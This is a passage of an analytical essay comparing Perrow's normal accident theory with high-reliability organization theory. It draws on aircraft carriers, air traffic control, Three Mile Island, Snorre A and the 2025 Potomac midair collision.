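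Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on how much each new guard is assumed to reduce the others' effectiveness. If each one instead makes the others 15 percent less effective than they were, the success rate peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and then falls slowly. If the reduction is 5 percent, five guards succeed 99 percent of the time. More guards might even make each one braver, since some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack they had no hope of stopping.

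There is no public data on how much guards shirk. A simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but it was built on those hypotheses, so it can only show what follows from them. Bunn suggested a better test that would compare guard forces of different sizes in the mock attacks nuclear sites already stage. Until someone runs that test, shirking is a good reason to give each guard or inspector a clear personal responsibility, but only a weak one for having fewer of them.

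### What "inevitable" means

If backups cannot remove the risk of an accident, some risk remains in every year of operation. Let *p* be the chance that a plant has a serious accident in a given year. The plant gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* is the number of plant-years (one plant running for one year), and accidents are independent of each other, the chance of at least one accident is

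1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Four hundred plants accumulate 4,000 plant-years in a decade. At 1 accident per 1,000 plant-years, a rate chosen for illustration, the chance of at least one accident in that decade is 98 percent. The table gives the chance for other rates and periods:

| Accident rate per plant-year | 400 plant-years | 4,000 plant-years | 40,000 plant-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 98% | over 99.9% |
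| 1 in 2,000 | 18% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 33% | 98% |

Suppose that better training, reporting and leadership cut the accident rate in half. The expected number of accidents in the decade falls from four to two, which might save many lives, but the chance of at least one is still 86 percent. Cutting the original rate to a tenth lowers that chance to 33 percent, but if the 400 plants run for a century at this lower rate, it is back to 98 percent. A better safety culture can lower *p* and delay the first accident, but it does not make the technology safe forever.

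The formula applies equally well to elevators and bakeries, so it does not establish Perrow's theory by itself. His distinctive claim is that in complex, tightly coupled systems *p* has a floor, a level above zero that no effort can reduce, because some dangerous interactions stay hidden. Without a floor, an accident need not be inevitable. If the 400 plants started at 1 in 1,000 and halved their accident rate every year, they could expect a total of only 0.8 accidents over all future time, and the chance of ever having one would be about 55 percent. No industry could keep up that pace indefinitely, but the example shows that inevitability depends on how *p* changes over time, which someone has to establish by studying the system.

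Once an accident is nearly certain, the most important question for policy is how much harm it would do. A society can plan for a factory fire every ten years, compensate the victims and rebuild, but it cannot do the same for an accident that makes a region uninhabitable. Even a much lower rate of such accidents may therefore be too high.

### What Perrow would abandon, restrict or improve

Perrow reserves his strongest recommendations for technologies with catastrophic potential. According to *Book Review*, a discussion of his work, he defines this as the ability to kill hundreds of people at once, or to shorten or badly damage the lives of thousands or even millions of others. He counts harm to bystanders and future generations as well as to workers and passengers.

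Perrow weighs this potential against the cost of the alternatives and sorts technologies into three groups. He would abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he thinks their risks outweigh any reasonable benefit. He considers marine transport and genetic engineering too useful to give up, so he would restrict them and accept the expense of making them safer. Chemical plants, aviation and mining need only modest improvements, since the people who run them already have some ability and incentive to correct their mistakes. At the end of *Normal Accidents*, he urges governments to regulate even though regulation is imperfect.

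Perrow puts chemical and nuclear plants in the same corner of his grid and expects both to have system accidents, but he would close only the nuclear plants. His case for abandoning nuclear power therefore depends on his estimates of the possible harm and of the alternatives, and a reader can accept his theory of accidents while rejecting those estimates. *Book Review* points out that his focus on accidents excludes the main harm from burning fossil fuels, which is spread over many people and happens in normal operation. Replacing nuclear plants with coal would avoid a rare catastrophe but pollute the air every day.

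Another option is to limit the damage an accident can do, though this does not lower *p*. *Risky business*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a later book by Perrow, reports that he expects protection against major disasters always to fall short, and therefore wants society to become less vulnerable to them.

### Leveson's reply

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues accept most of Perrow's argument about redundancy. They agree that it adds complexity, encourages people to take risks, and does not protect against design errors. They say it works best when the system is loosely coupled and the danger comes from individual parts failing at random.

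They read Perrow as arguing that every effort to make a complex, tightly coupled system safer adds complexity and therefore makes accidents more likely. They disagree because redundancy is only one way to make a system safer, and they rank it among the least effective and most expensive. Designers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary parts, decouple the parts that remain, or shape connectors so that workers cannot easily join the wrong wires. These methods don't have to add complexity, and some reduce it.

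The reply is strong for methods that remove a hazard or a connection. If a plant no longer stores a poisonous gas, nobody has to foresee all the ways the gas might escape. The reply is weaker for others on the list, such as monitoring and interlocks (devices that block dangerous actions), because these usually add parts that can fail or mislead people. At Three Mile Island, the indicator light for the relief valve was a monitoring device, and it misled the operators.

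Dulac and colleagues' claim that redundancy is the only engineering solution Perrow considers is also unfair. He calls for redesign throughout his work, and gives air traffic control as an example of a system that became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft apart and assign them narrow lanes. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay comparing the two approaches, notes that Leveson addresses the same features of systems as Perrow but with more confidence. Leveson and Perrow differ mainly over how often a simpler design is available with acceptable trade-offs.

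Dulac and colleagues believe simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but they do not show how often. Leveson and colleagues concede that such designs are often less efficient and may not do the job well enough. For example, the change that made the relief valve less critical after Three Mile Island reduced the owners' production somewhat. Other hazards are part of the technology, such as the heat a reactor core keeps producing after shutdown.

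Perrow's pessimism is therefore justified for a design that remains complex and tightly coupled and that many operators run for many years. More backups and better attitudes can make accidents in such a system rarer, but they don't justify expecting none at all. His pessimism is not justified for whole industries, because two reactors can differ greatly in how their parts are connected and in how much time the crew has to respond. Leveson and colleagues also argue that he misclassifies several industries. Engineers can estimate the risk that remains after a redesign, but they can't determine whether it is acceptable, because that also depends on moral and political judgments. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who once ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called such questions "trans-scientific".

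## Central control, local discretion and the claim that culture supplies both

When engineers cannot simplify or decouple a dangerous system, its safety depends heavily on the organization that runs it. Perrow argued that no organization can fully ensure that safety, because tight coupling requires central control while complexity requires local discretion. High-reliability theorists replied that a shared culture can provide both at once. If they are right, culture can overcome a difficulty that Perrow thought was inherent in the technology.

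### Perrow's dilemma

When something goes wrong in a tightly coupled system, people must respond immediately and coordinate their actions. They have no time to confer, and an action that makes sense in one part of a plant may undo what someone is attempting in another. A central authority therefore has to plan the responses in advance, drill the staff in them and insist on obedience. Routine work needs coordination too, because two conflicting jobs can quickly lead to disaster. Offshore oil platforms, for example, use work permits to prevent such conflicts.

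Complex systems produce unforeseen problems, so people at the center cannot write procedures for them in advance. The people closest to a problem need the freedom to investigate it, talk directly to colleagues in other units, and try something that is not in the manual.

A report by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, sets out the advice that follows for each cell of Perrow's grid:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
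|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Centralize | Centralize and decentralize |
| **Loose coupling** | Either will work | Decentralize |

Perrow concluded that the advice in the upper right cell is impossible to follow. As SINTEF remarks, the argument sounds like a tautology when put that way. It also overlooks that an organization makes thousands of decisions and can easily centralize some while delegating others. The dilemma is serious only where a single decision needs both a fast, coordinated response and a fresh diagnosis by the people on the spot.

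The operators at Three Mile Island had only a few minutes to act when they cut the cooling water, and they followed a rule they had all learned in training that did not fit the situation. Telling operators to trust their own judgment might not solve this problem. Leveson and colleagues point out that operators have prevented some accidents by ignoring procedures and caused others in the same way, and that people can usually tell which case they are in only afterwards.

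### Centralizing the premises

In *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987), the organizational theorist Karl Weick argued that an organization can combine central control with local discretion by centralizing the premises of decisions and leaving the decisions to its members. A premise is something a person takes for granted when deciding, such as which danger matters most, what counts as a warning, or when to stop work. People who have learned the same premises tend to make compatible decisions without waiting for orders.

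Suppose two sailors in different parts of a ship discover smoke and cannot reach each other. If both have learned to close the doors before fighting a fire, each can act immediately and rely on the other to do the same. An order from the bridge would coordinate them equally well, but it would take longer. The central control took place months earlier, when the sailors were learning the job, so it does not conflict with their discretion during the fire.

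Weick therefore saw culture as a substitute for close supervision and detailed procedures. He thought people pass it on largely through stories, because ordinary language can convey much more than a procedure, an accident form or a table of statistics. A story about a fire can tell a newcomer what the first signs looked like, what the crew mistook them for, and who finally spoke up. In *Doing No Harm*, a later paper on health care, the management researchers Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick again describe safety culture partly in terms of premises, as involving actions that single out those relevant to safety.

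But a shared premise can also be a common cause of failure. The rule against filling the pressurizer coordinated the crew at Three Mile Island well, and following it led them to uncover the core. The sociologist Barry Turner described this problem in 1978, in a passage that *Organizing for Reliability* reprints. He wrote, as a caricature, that organizations coordinate their decision makers by persuading them to "agree they will all neglect the same kinds of considerations".

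Weick's article contains part of an answer, because he also recommended that organizations increase their "human complexity" to match the complexity of their technology, and improve communication among their members. People can agree about what matters most while differing in what they know and notice. A crew like that would be harder to mislead, but this is harder to achieve than a uniform culture, because the members have to share enough premises to act together without sharing the mistaken ones, and nobody knows for certain before an accident which premises are mistaken.

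### Authority that shifts with the work

Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a related answer by watching organizations at work. Their 1987 paper, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers. A carrier formally has a steep hierarchy, clear chains of command, and means of enforcing authority "far beyond those of any civilian organization". The researchers had expected a constant series of formal orders and salutes, and were surprised to find the crew flexible and adaptable in its daily work.

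La Porte and Paula Consolini developed the point in a 1991 article, *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*. In routine periods, rank and written procedures govern the work. When the tempo rises, authority moves informally to whoever is most competent at the task, and people of lower rank may direct their superiors. In an emergency, the crew turns to rehearsed roles. Air traffic controllers adapt similarly. When one has a particularly heavy load, others may take over some tasks or sit alongside as "an extra pair of eyes".

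Weick argues that culture provides central control and local discretion at once, but the organizations studied by the Berkeley group alternate between them. On an aircraft carrier, the hierarchy loosens when work is busiest. SINTEF cites a successful Second World War commando unit that did the opposite. All its members helped plan a mission and looked for the best suggestion, but the commanding officer made every decision during the mission itself.

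Giving local staff more authority helped the crew of the Norwegian platform Snorre A control an accident. On November 28, 2004, gas from a damaged well began to boil up through the sea around the platform, which had 261 people on board. To regain control, the crew had to pump heavy drilling mud into the well. The pumps needed the main power supply, which was off because it might have ignited the gas. A ship bringing more mud might have ignited it too. Nobody had anticipated this combination, and no emergency plan covered it. Managers on land handed the platform manager their authority to make decisions and commit resources. The crew then improvised a plan, carried it out as a coordinated group, and brought the well under control.

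Snorre A supports the high-reliability theorists' claim that people can combine central and local control in a crisis. It is less encouraging about prevention, because the organization that improvised so well had also caused the crisis. The planners had not considered the work on the well particularly dangerous. They canceled a meeting to review its risks because the drilling rig became available early, although SINTEF cautions that nobody can know whether the meeting would have caught the problem. Norway's petroleum safety regulator later found many failures to maintain two independent barriers against the pressure in the well.

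Shifting authority also works only if people notice that the situation has changed. A carrier's crew knows when aircraft are about to land, and the crew on Snorre A could see the sea boiling. The crew at Three Mile Island did not know that the reactor was losing water, so they could not hand the problem to the right expert.

Leveson and colleagues identify another condition for local discretion, which is that the decision must be safe to make without knowing what is happening elsewhere. The Berkeley researchers had been impressed that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can stop a landing. But that sailor cannot order a landing, and stopping one is almost always safe because carriers usually operate in areas with little other traffic. At a busy airport the same decision can be dangerous. Pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft they had no way of knowing about,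 which were taking off from a perpendicular runway. Pilots' good judgment is not enough to prevent this, so airports have to use different procedures or build new runways.

Local discretion is therefore safest where designers have provided an action that does no harm even if the person taking it misunderstands the wider situation. The operators at Three Mile Island thought they had no such action, because they believed that either too little or too much water could damage the plant. Designers provide such an action largely by decoupling parts of the system. Perrow recommended decoupling, so his remedy may explain part of the aircraft carriers' success with delegation.

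### Four conditions and five habits

Dulac and colleagues find four conditions for reliability in the school's writings. Leaders prioritize both safety and performance, and everyone agrees on these goals. The organization maintains a "culture of reliability" while centralizing and decentralizing its operations. It learns as much as it can from accidents and near misses, and it uses redundancy extensively. A list by Sagan, reproduced in *High reliability organizations*, adds continuous training and the simulation of imagined failures.

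The redundancy that most interested these researchers consists of people who can catch each other's mistakes. Ragnar Rosness and colleagues at SINTEF divide this into two requirements. Coworkers must be able to see one another's work and know enough about it to recognize an error, and they must be willing to speak up and accept correction. Both are necessary, because someone who works alone has nobody to notice an error, and a crowded control room gives little protection if nobody dares to question the supervisor.

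Norwegian railways show that an organization can write this kind of redundancy into its rules and also remove it. Until 1997, the driver and the main conductor each had to check that the signal was green before a train left a station. The railways then made the driver solely responsible, although the railway inspectorate refused to accept the change. In 2001, after a disastrous collision at Åsta, the rail administration decided to bring back the double check. An older system on the same line used telegraph messages between stations to reserve each stretch of track. Drivers knew in advance where to wait for an oncoming train, so they would refuse to leave if a station wrongly told them to go. These checks depended on procedure at least as much as on culture.

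Weick turned to the habits of mind behind reliable work. With Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, he described five of them in 1999 under the name "mindfulness". He and Sutcliffe then recast them as advice for managers in a 2001 book, which SINTEF summarizes:

- Preoccupation with failure means looking for small symptoms of trouble, on the assumption that nobody has yet seen every way the system can fail. Managers can encourage it by restating goals as things that must not happen.
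- Reluctance to simplify means not forcing an odd event into a familiar category. An organization can ask people from different professional backgrounds to examine it. Before the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, senior NASA managers instead treated a strike by a piece of foam as one more of the many debris strikes they had seen.
- Sensitivity to operations means paying close attention to the work itself, where problems show up while they are still small. If a refinery pump keeps failing, for instance, staff treat the failures as information and share them.
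- Commitment to resilience means preparing to contain errors that get through. People learn more than their own job, and they seek quick feedback on anything they improvise so that they can drop it if it makes matters worse.
- Deference to expertise means letting a decision move to the person who knows most about the problem, who may not be the person accountable for it.

Some of these habits would have helped at Three Mile Island, where a colleague with a different background might have questioned the supervisor's harmless explanation for the hot drain pipe. But a crew that refused to simplify any of the early alarms would have had no time to act, and people who are reluctant to simplify still have to work out which simplifications to distrust.

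The habits also leave out much of what other high-reliability researchers consider important. *High reliability organizations* notes that Weick and Sutcliffe give little prominence to a safety executive with real power outside the production hierarchy, or to top managers who put safety ahead of cost. Andrew Hopkins, also a critic of Perrow, has stressed that high reliability consists of organizational practices and not just individual mindsets. People report errors because they expect something to improve as a result, so a company that campaigns for mindfulness but never repairs the faults people report will soon stop receiving reports.

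### Whether the culture needs a barracks

Sagan and Perrow doubted that ordinary employers could create a culture strong enough to replace central control. To get thousands of people to work from the same assumptions, an organization has to select them carefully, train them intensively and keep competing influences away. Armed forces can do this because recruits live where they work and have to obey orders. Sagan thought that extending this discipline and isolation to civilian industry would be incompatible with democratic values.

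The choice of cases lends this objection some support. Most of the early studies concerned aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. The first two are military, and SINTEF describes the others as strongly influenced by military culture. Former submariners made up much of the staff at American nuclear plants. On one carrier, a petty officer told Rochlin and colleagues that he was responsible for the lives of his gang, but that in civilian life he was "the kind of guy you wouldn't like to meet on a dark street". If life on board explains the difference, few employers could reproduce it, because few have that much influence over their staff.

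Discipline can also damage safety directly. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examines how the American military handled nuclear weapons during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. In his account, very strict discipline could make people too loyal, too secretive and too ready to dismiss outside advice, and they sometimes concealed safety problems to protect the institution's reputation. A culture that makes people act alike may also make them protect one another, which weakens the reporting that both Reason and the high-reliability theorists depend on.

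None of this proves that only a military organization can be highly reliable. The Berkeley group found that carrier crews worked well partly because they set rank aside when they were busy. SINTEF thinks Scandinavian employees would not accept military discipline, but it reports preliminary evidence that some offshore platforms have built considerable redundancy among their staff without such discipline. This evidence is thin. It suggests that civilian employers can achieve at least the mutual checking, but does not establish that they can achieve the uniform premises that Weick's answer depends on.

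Ordinary business decisions can undo even the mutual checking. Low staffing leaves nobody free to watch a colleague's work, and people from different contractors may not trust each other enough to correct mistakes. Critics of NASA made a similar complaint about the shuttle program, where budget pressure had led the agency to replace some dedicated staff with contractors who had "dual loyalties".

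### Reliable work toward the wrong goal

Weick's answer depends on people sharing premises that put safety first, or at least rank it high enough. Leveson and colleagues object that reliability and safety are different properties. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification for a given time under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant is reliable but unsafe if it produces chemicals on schedule while poisoning its neighbors.

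The distinction holds even when no part fails. The Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, crashed because its software mistook a stray signal from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut down the engines. Such a signal was normal for the legs, and everything worked as specified. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen found a similar pattern in human decisions when he analyzed the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge in Belgium. Those who designed the ship, designed the harbor, managed the cargo and set the timetable made their decisions separately. Each decision could look correct to the person making it, but together they led to the accident. More conscientious work by each person would not necessarily have prevented it.

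Employees can also be very reliable in serving a goal that makes accidents more likely. Before the Columbia accident, NASA gave all its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a launch deadline for the International Space Station. Management continued to say that safety came first, but employees could see from the countdown every day which target their superiors were watching. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the school's first condition, agreement on the priority of safety, is "almost never possible" unless safety is the organization's main purpose.

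They argue that the Berkeley group studied organizations where this agreement was easy to reach. Air traffic control exists largely to keep aircraft apart. A carrier in peacetime launches aircraft for training, so its officers can postpone flights in bad weather with little harm. In war they would have to weigh the safety of aircraft and crew against the needs of the battle.

This account goes too far, because carriers do face conflicting goals in peacetime. Rochlin and colleagues report that flight operations at sea involved the greatest tension between safety and efficiency of all the activities they studied. Leveson and colleagues themselves observe that a carrier could have fewer accidents if it landed aircraft more slowly and let only its most experienced pilots fly, but that this would defeat the purpose of training for combat. Unlike most companies, though, carriers lose little by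 waiting a day, and no competitor gains when they do.

An organization with other purposes cannot literally put safety first. A space agency that always did so would never launch anything. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components, including some with backups, whose failure could destroy it, and at any time NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force that allowed flights to go ahead with potential problems unresolved. In medicine, a doctor often has to weigh the risk of a treatment against the risk of leaving the patient untreated, so "put safety first" does not settle the choice. Staff in such organizations need to know how much risk the organization accepts, who decides, and what evidence would make it stop. A shared commitment to safety may make them more willing to ask these questions, but managers still have to answer them.

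### The 1994 exchange

Sagan's book presented normal accident theory and high-reliability theory as competitors and concluded that the evidence favored Perrow. The two sides debated the book in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* in 1994. Perrow welcomed it as an "enhancement" of his theory, and La Porte and Rochlin wrote a rejoinder. The Berkeley group had set out to explain how certain organizations kept serious failures so rare, which is a different question from whether any organization can avoid accidents forever.

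Rasmussen also thought that Sagan had exaggerated the disagreement. In a paper from the same year, he pointed out that Perrow had never told organizations to avoid redundancy and that the Berkeley researchers had never claimed their organizations could not fail. He considered redundancy essential in hazardous work because people will always make errors, but he thought it was hard to preserve. When competition is fierce, managers become less willing to pay for protection against very rare events.

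If La Porte and Rochlin claimed only to describe reliable organizations, their work does not contradict Perrow's prediction, because an organization with a low accident rate can still have an accident eventually. But their work could still refute his claim that no organization can be sufficiently centralized and decentralized at once. A single organization that managed both, in a system that really is complex and tightly coupled, would be enough. If the Berkeley group found only what reliable organizations have in common, managers cannot assume that adopting the same features will make their own organizations reliable. Weick and Sutcliffe's advice to managers depends on the stronger claim that these features produce reliability.

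The argument resumed in 2009. According to *Reconciliation can lead to better application*, a reply to Perrow published that year, he still held that such accidents are inevitable whether or not an organization follows high-reliability practices. He also insisted that a system's complexity and coupling do not change over time. Weick had argued in 1990 that they can change, in a study of the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife. The airport was extremely crowded that day, the aircraft were large for its narrow runway, and visibility was poor. Weick thought these conditions, along with misunderstandings between the tower and the crews, made the system more complex and more tightly coupled than usual.

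The Snorre A case supports Weick on this point, because a well that its planners considered only somewhat complex became extremely difficult to understand within hours. If complexity and coupling can rise that quickly, an organization has a reason to change its structure as conditions change, as the Berkeley group observed. A system can also move into the dangerous corner of Perrow's grid while the people running it still think it is in a safer one.

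The two schools also make different testable predictions. Weick and Sutcliffe present the same five habits as useful almost everywhere, while Perrow expects the best form of organization to depend on the technology. A study could compare similar organizations in different cells of his grid to see whether the same practices help equally in each. SINTEF knew of no such study when it revised its report in 2010.

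## Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids as counterexamples

Without such a comparison, the case for high-reliability theory rests largely on the organizations its founders chose to study. In the mid-1980s the Berkeley group picked three that seemed to do dangerous work almost without failure: the US Navy's aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, and electricity grid control at Pacific Gas & Electric, a Californian utility. The researchers studied only units within these organizations. As *Organizing for Reliability* points out, flight operations are only part of what a carrier does, and a carrier is only part of a navy. A good record in one unit may therefore be weak evidence about the rest of the organization.

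### Roberts's test

In 1990 Karlene Roberts proposed identifying high-reliability organizations by asking how many times an organization could have failed with catastrophic results but did not. By her test, which Dulac and colleagues quote, an organization is highly reliable if the answer is on the order of tens of thousands.

Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organization still in business would pass the test, because one can imagine a hazardous operation failing at any second of the day. A grid operator who could black out a region in any minute has about 526,000 chances to do so every year. The test also counts the failures an organization avoided without subtracting the ones that happened. An airline with 50,000 safe flights and five crashes would pass, although it crashed about once every 10,000 flights.

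Even a perfect record can be weak evidence of safety. If an organization has had 30,000 independent chances to fail and never failed, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 10,000. At an airport with 24,000 takeoffs and landings a month, that rate would mean more than two disasters a month. Dulac and colleagues would instead compare accident rates for a particular activity over a common period of operation. This is a better measure, but the Berkeley group's early work did not include such rates for two of the three cases.

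### Life on the carriers

Rochlin and colleagues spent considerable time aboard two carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, watching the crews and interviewing sailors of all ranks. They followed the ships under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. Roberts also observed the first sea trials of a third carrier, the Theodore Roosevelt. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine Corps pilot, arranged the team's access.

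Their most precise evidence concerns the arresting gear. An aircraft lands on a carrier by catching a cable with a hook on its tail, and engines below the deck absorb the pull. Crews must set these engines for the weight of each aircraft. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can tear the hook off, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea. Each of the four engines was in a separate compartment and was set by hand by a different team. Up to a dozen people around the ship listened to the settings over the communications network, ready to react to anything that sounded wrong.

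In April 1987, while the researchers were aboard, the Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing. Each landing needs four settings, so this represented about a million settings. There was no record of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. Experienced sailors thought that six or seven serious errors of this kind had occurred in the entire fleet over twenty years. The researchers therefore estimated a rate of about one in a million settings, or one in 250,000 landings.

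At that rate, an average ship with the Enterprise's history would have had about one serious error, with a 37 percent chance of having none. The Enterprise's clean record is therefore less impressive than the fleet's low rate, which is itself based on senior sailors' memories. Crews did not document the errors they corrected in time, so nobody knows how often cross-checking prevented an accident.

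### The Navy's accident rate

A wrong setting is only one of many ways to lose an aircraft. Broader figures come from Naval Safety Command (2026), which counts "Class A" mishaps, the Navy's most serious category. It includes deaths, destroyed aircraft and very expensive damage. These are the rates per 100,000 flight hours, with the number of mishaps in parentheses:

| | Fiscal 2026, to August 25 | Fiscal 2025 | Average, fiscal 2016–2025 |
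|---|---|---|---|
| All aviation mishaps | 2.12 (14) | 1.60 (12) | 1.31 (10.7) |
| Flight mishaps, crewed aircraft | 1.36 (9) | 1.46 (11) | 1.00 (8.2) |

The first row includes drones and accidents on the ground, which account for much of the rise in 2026. Both rows include flying from bases on land, so neither measures the risk of operating from a carrier. An airline industry that flew ten million hours a year at the Navy's average rate for flight mishaps would have 100 such mishaps a year. Dulac and colleagues say that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other hazardous activities, though they cite no figures.

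Naval flying used to be far more dangerous. Flight Safety Australia reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, though these counts are not adjusted for fleet size or hours flown. The Navy also replaced straight flight decks with angled ones, gave pilots an optical landing system, and put approaches under radar control. Better training and habits probably contributed too, but their effect cannot be separated from that of the new equipment using these totals.

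The Berkeley group observed carriers in peacetime, and Dulac and colleagues suspected that combat would change the results. They found no statistics to test this, so they cited the grounding of the Enterprise and the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes. Neither incident is good evidence about carrier flying in combat. The Vincennes was a cruiser, and according to Rochlin and colleagues, the Enterprise hit a rock off San Diego, possibly in part because of a difficult exercise that combined elements of two exercises. The grounding better illustrates how a ship can have an excellent record on the flight deck and a serious accident elsewhere.

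Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* reports that major aviation accidents in the Navy and Marine Corps rose from eight to 14 in fiscal 2025, several of them during combat operations on the carrier Truman. The Navy's flight mishap rate was its highest in 11 years (Everstine 2025, *U.S. Navy's Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest In 11 Years*). Combat may well have made flying more dangerous, but the numbers are too small to establish that from one year. If the Navy's underlying rate had stayed at its ten-year average, chance alone would produce 11 or more flight mishaps in about one year in seven.

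### Are carriers complex and tightly coupled?

Rochlin and colleagues wrote that no one on or off an aircraft carrier could know the content and sequence of every task needed to fly its aircraft safely. They also described a crowded deck where a mistake in one place can block work in another. One of the researchers, practicing on the model the crew used to plan where to park aircraft, jammed the model deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft over the side.

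This complexity differs somewhat from the kind Perrow described. A carrier's crew has many jobs to coordinate, but they know most of the ways a landing can go wrong. La Porte and Consolini, from the Berkeley group, wrote that high-reliability organizations make decisions with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", and that their technical processes are relatively stable and well understood. Dulac and colleagues reply that an organization with such knowledge is not interactively complex.

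A carrier is tightly coupled in some respects and loosely coupled in others. A pilot who is about to touch down has only a second or two to correct a mistake, but before that he can usually go around and try again. Fuel, running engines and live bombs are also close together on the deck, which makes it resemble the systems Perrow worried about. On balance, a carrier in peacetime is tightly coupled for brief periods and only moderately complex, so its safety record is weak evidence against his theory.

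The organization still deserves some of the credit. Almost the entire crew of a carrier changed about every forty months, and half its officers changed each year. Officers and sailors were therefore always training their successors while learning their own work. Chief petty officers, who often had long service in one specialty, carried knowledge from ship to ship.

Two observations indicate how much this training mattered. A member of the team watched a new carrier come out of the shipyard and was struck by how much its crew had to learn before they could begin serious flying. The Navy had cut two weeks from another carrier's training before deployment to save money, so its crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea. They succeeded, but the researchers thought the risks were visibly higher. The ship and its aircraft would have been the same with two more weeks of training,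 so the added risk came from the lack of practice.

Stable, well-understood technology is probably the main reason carriers can be run this safely, because crews can learn it. Constant training best explains how a crew of young newcomers learns it. The same culture had a weakness. The researchers called the Navy a "can-do" organization, reluctant to admit it was not ready until the situation was "far into the red zone".

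### How air traffic control creates slack

Air traffic controllers work very differently from carrier crews. Rochlin and colleagues noted that controllers "deliberately stay far away from the edge" and follow fixed rules with wide safety margins, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart. Controllers also tended to stay in their jobs, and their equipment seldom changed. The researchers put the chance of a midair collision on a domestic airline flight at roughly one in a million, but they offered this as a comparison with errors on carriers and did not explain how they calculated it.

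Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the airspace into sectors and each flight into phases, so that each controller is responsible for a limited number of aircraft. Aircraft pass from one sector or phase to the next through a controlled handoff. The designers also reserved some airspace for particular kinds of flying, to keep different kinds of traffic apart. Aircraft carry devices that warn the crew if another aircraft or the ground is too close.

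The required distance between aircraft gives controllers time, or slack in Perrow's terms. Suppose one aircraft is five nautical miles behind another and flying 60 knots faster. If the controller has forgotten about it, the controller, a colleague or either crew still has five minutes to notice. If Leveson and colleagues are right, air traffic control supports Perrow's theory, because it is safe for the reason he gave.

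Reasoning about a system's coupling can become circular. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues reproduce, Perrow acknowledged that he might have inferred some systems' coupling from their accident records. His example was air traffic control. If it has few accidents, one may decide that it "must" be loosely coupled and then look for evidence. Leveson and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they point to features that anyone can verify without knowing the accident rate. Their argument also implies that air traffic control will be most dangerous where these features are missing.

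### The collision near Washington

On the night of January 29, 2025, an American Airlines flight operated by PSA Airlines collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the airplane and the three on the helicopter died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings a year later in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

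The airplane was approaching runway 1 when the controller asked the crew to land on runway 33 instead, as NTSB (2026) explained in testimony to Congress. The new approach took the airplane across the river, where the helicopter was flying south along a published path called Route 4. Because of poor radio reception, the helicopter crew did not hear that the airplane was circling to a different runway, so they did not expect it to cross their path. Their instructor reported having the traffic in sight, without having positively identified the airplane, and asked for "visual separation". The controller approved the request, which made the helicopter crew responsible for seeing the airplane and staying clear of it.

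One controller was handling both the helicopters and the airport's other traffic, and the workload was high. Shortly before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter crew to confirm that they could see the airplane, while an automatic conflict alert sounded in the tower. About four seconds later, the controller told the crew to pass behind the airplane, and they again said they had it in sight. The aircraft collided at about 300 feet, according to the NTSB, although the limit on that part of Route 4 was 200 feet. The airplane's crew had seen the helicopter only about one second earlier. Their collision warning system had alerted them to nearby traffic, but the airplane was too low for the system to issue avoidance instructions.

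ALXnow's *NTSB recommends permanent changes to DCA helicopter routes after fatal crash* (2025) reported that even a helicopter flying at the 200-foot limit over the river's eastern shore would pass only 75 feet below an airplane approaching runway 33. The Army had not made sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters were allowed to be. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed wrongly believed that staying at or below the published altitude would keep them clear of airliners.

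The route and the runway approach were therefore very close together, and controllers relied on pilots to stay apart by sight. The NTSB listed the placement of the route first among the probable causes, along with the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) failure to review it and to act on earlier recommendations. It also found that using visual separation to keep traffic moving had gradually become normal.

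### Fifteen thousand close approaches

Much of the evidence of danger was available before the accident. The airport had 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings from October 2021 to December 2024. Defense News' *Safety board calls to end helo flights* (2025) reports that in that period an airliner and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet apart vertically 15,214 times, or about once for every 62 takeoffs or landings. In 85 cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, or about once for every 11,000 takeoffs or landings.

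Fifteen thousand occasions on which a collision could have happened but didn't would meet the "tens of thousands" threshold in Roberts's test, so the airport would have counted as a high-reliability organization a month before the accident. Many of these encounters were probably not close to collisions, but this only makes the test harder to apply, because someone has to decide what counts as a chance to fail.

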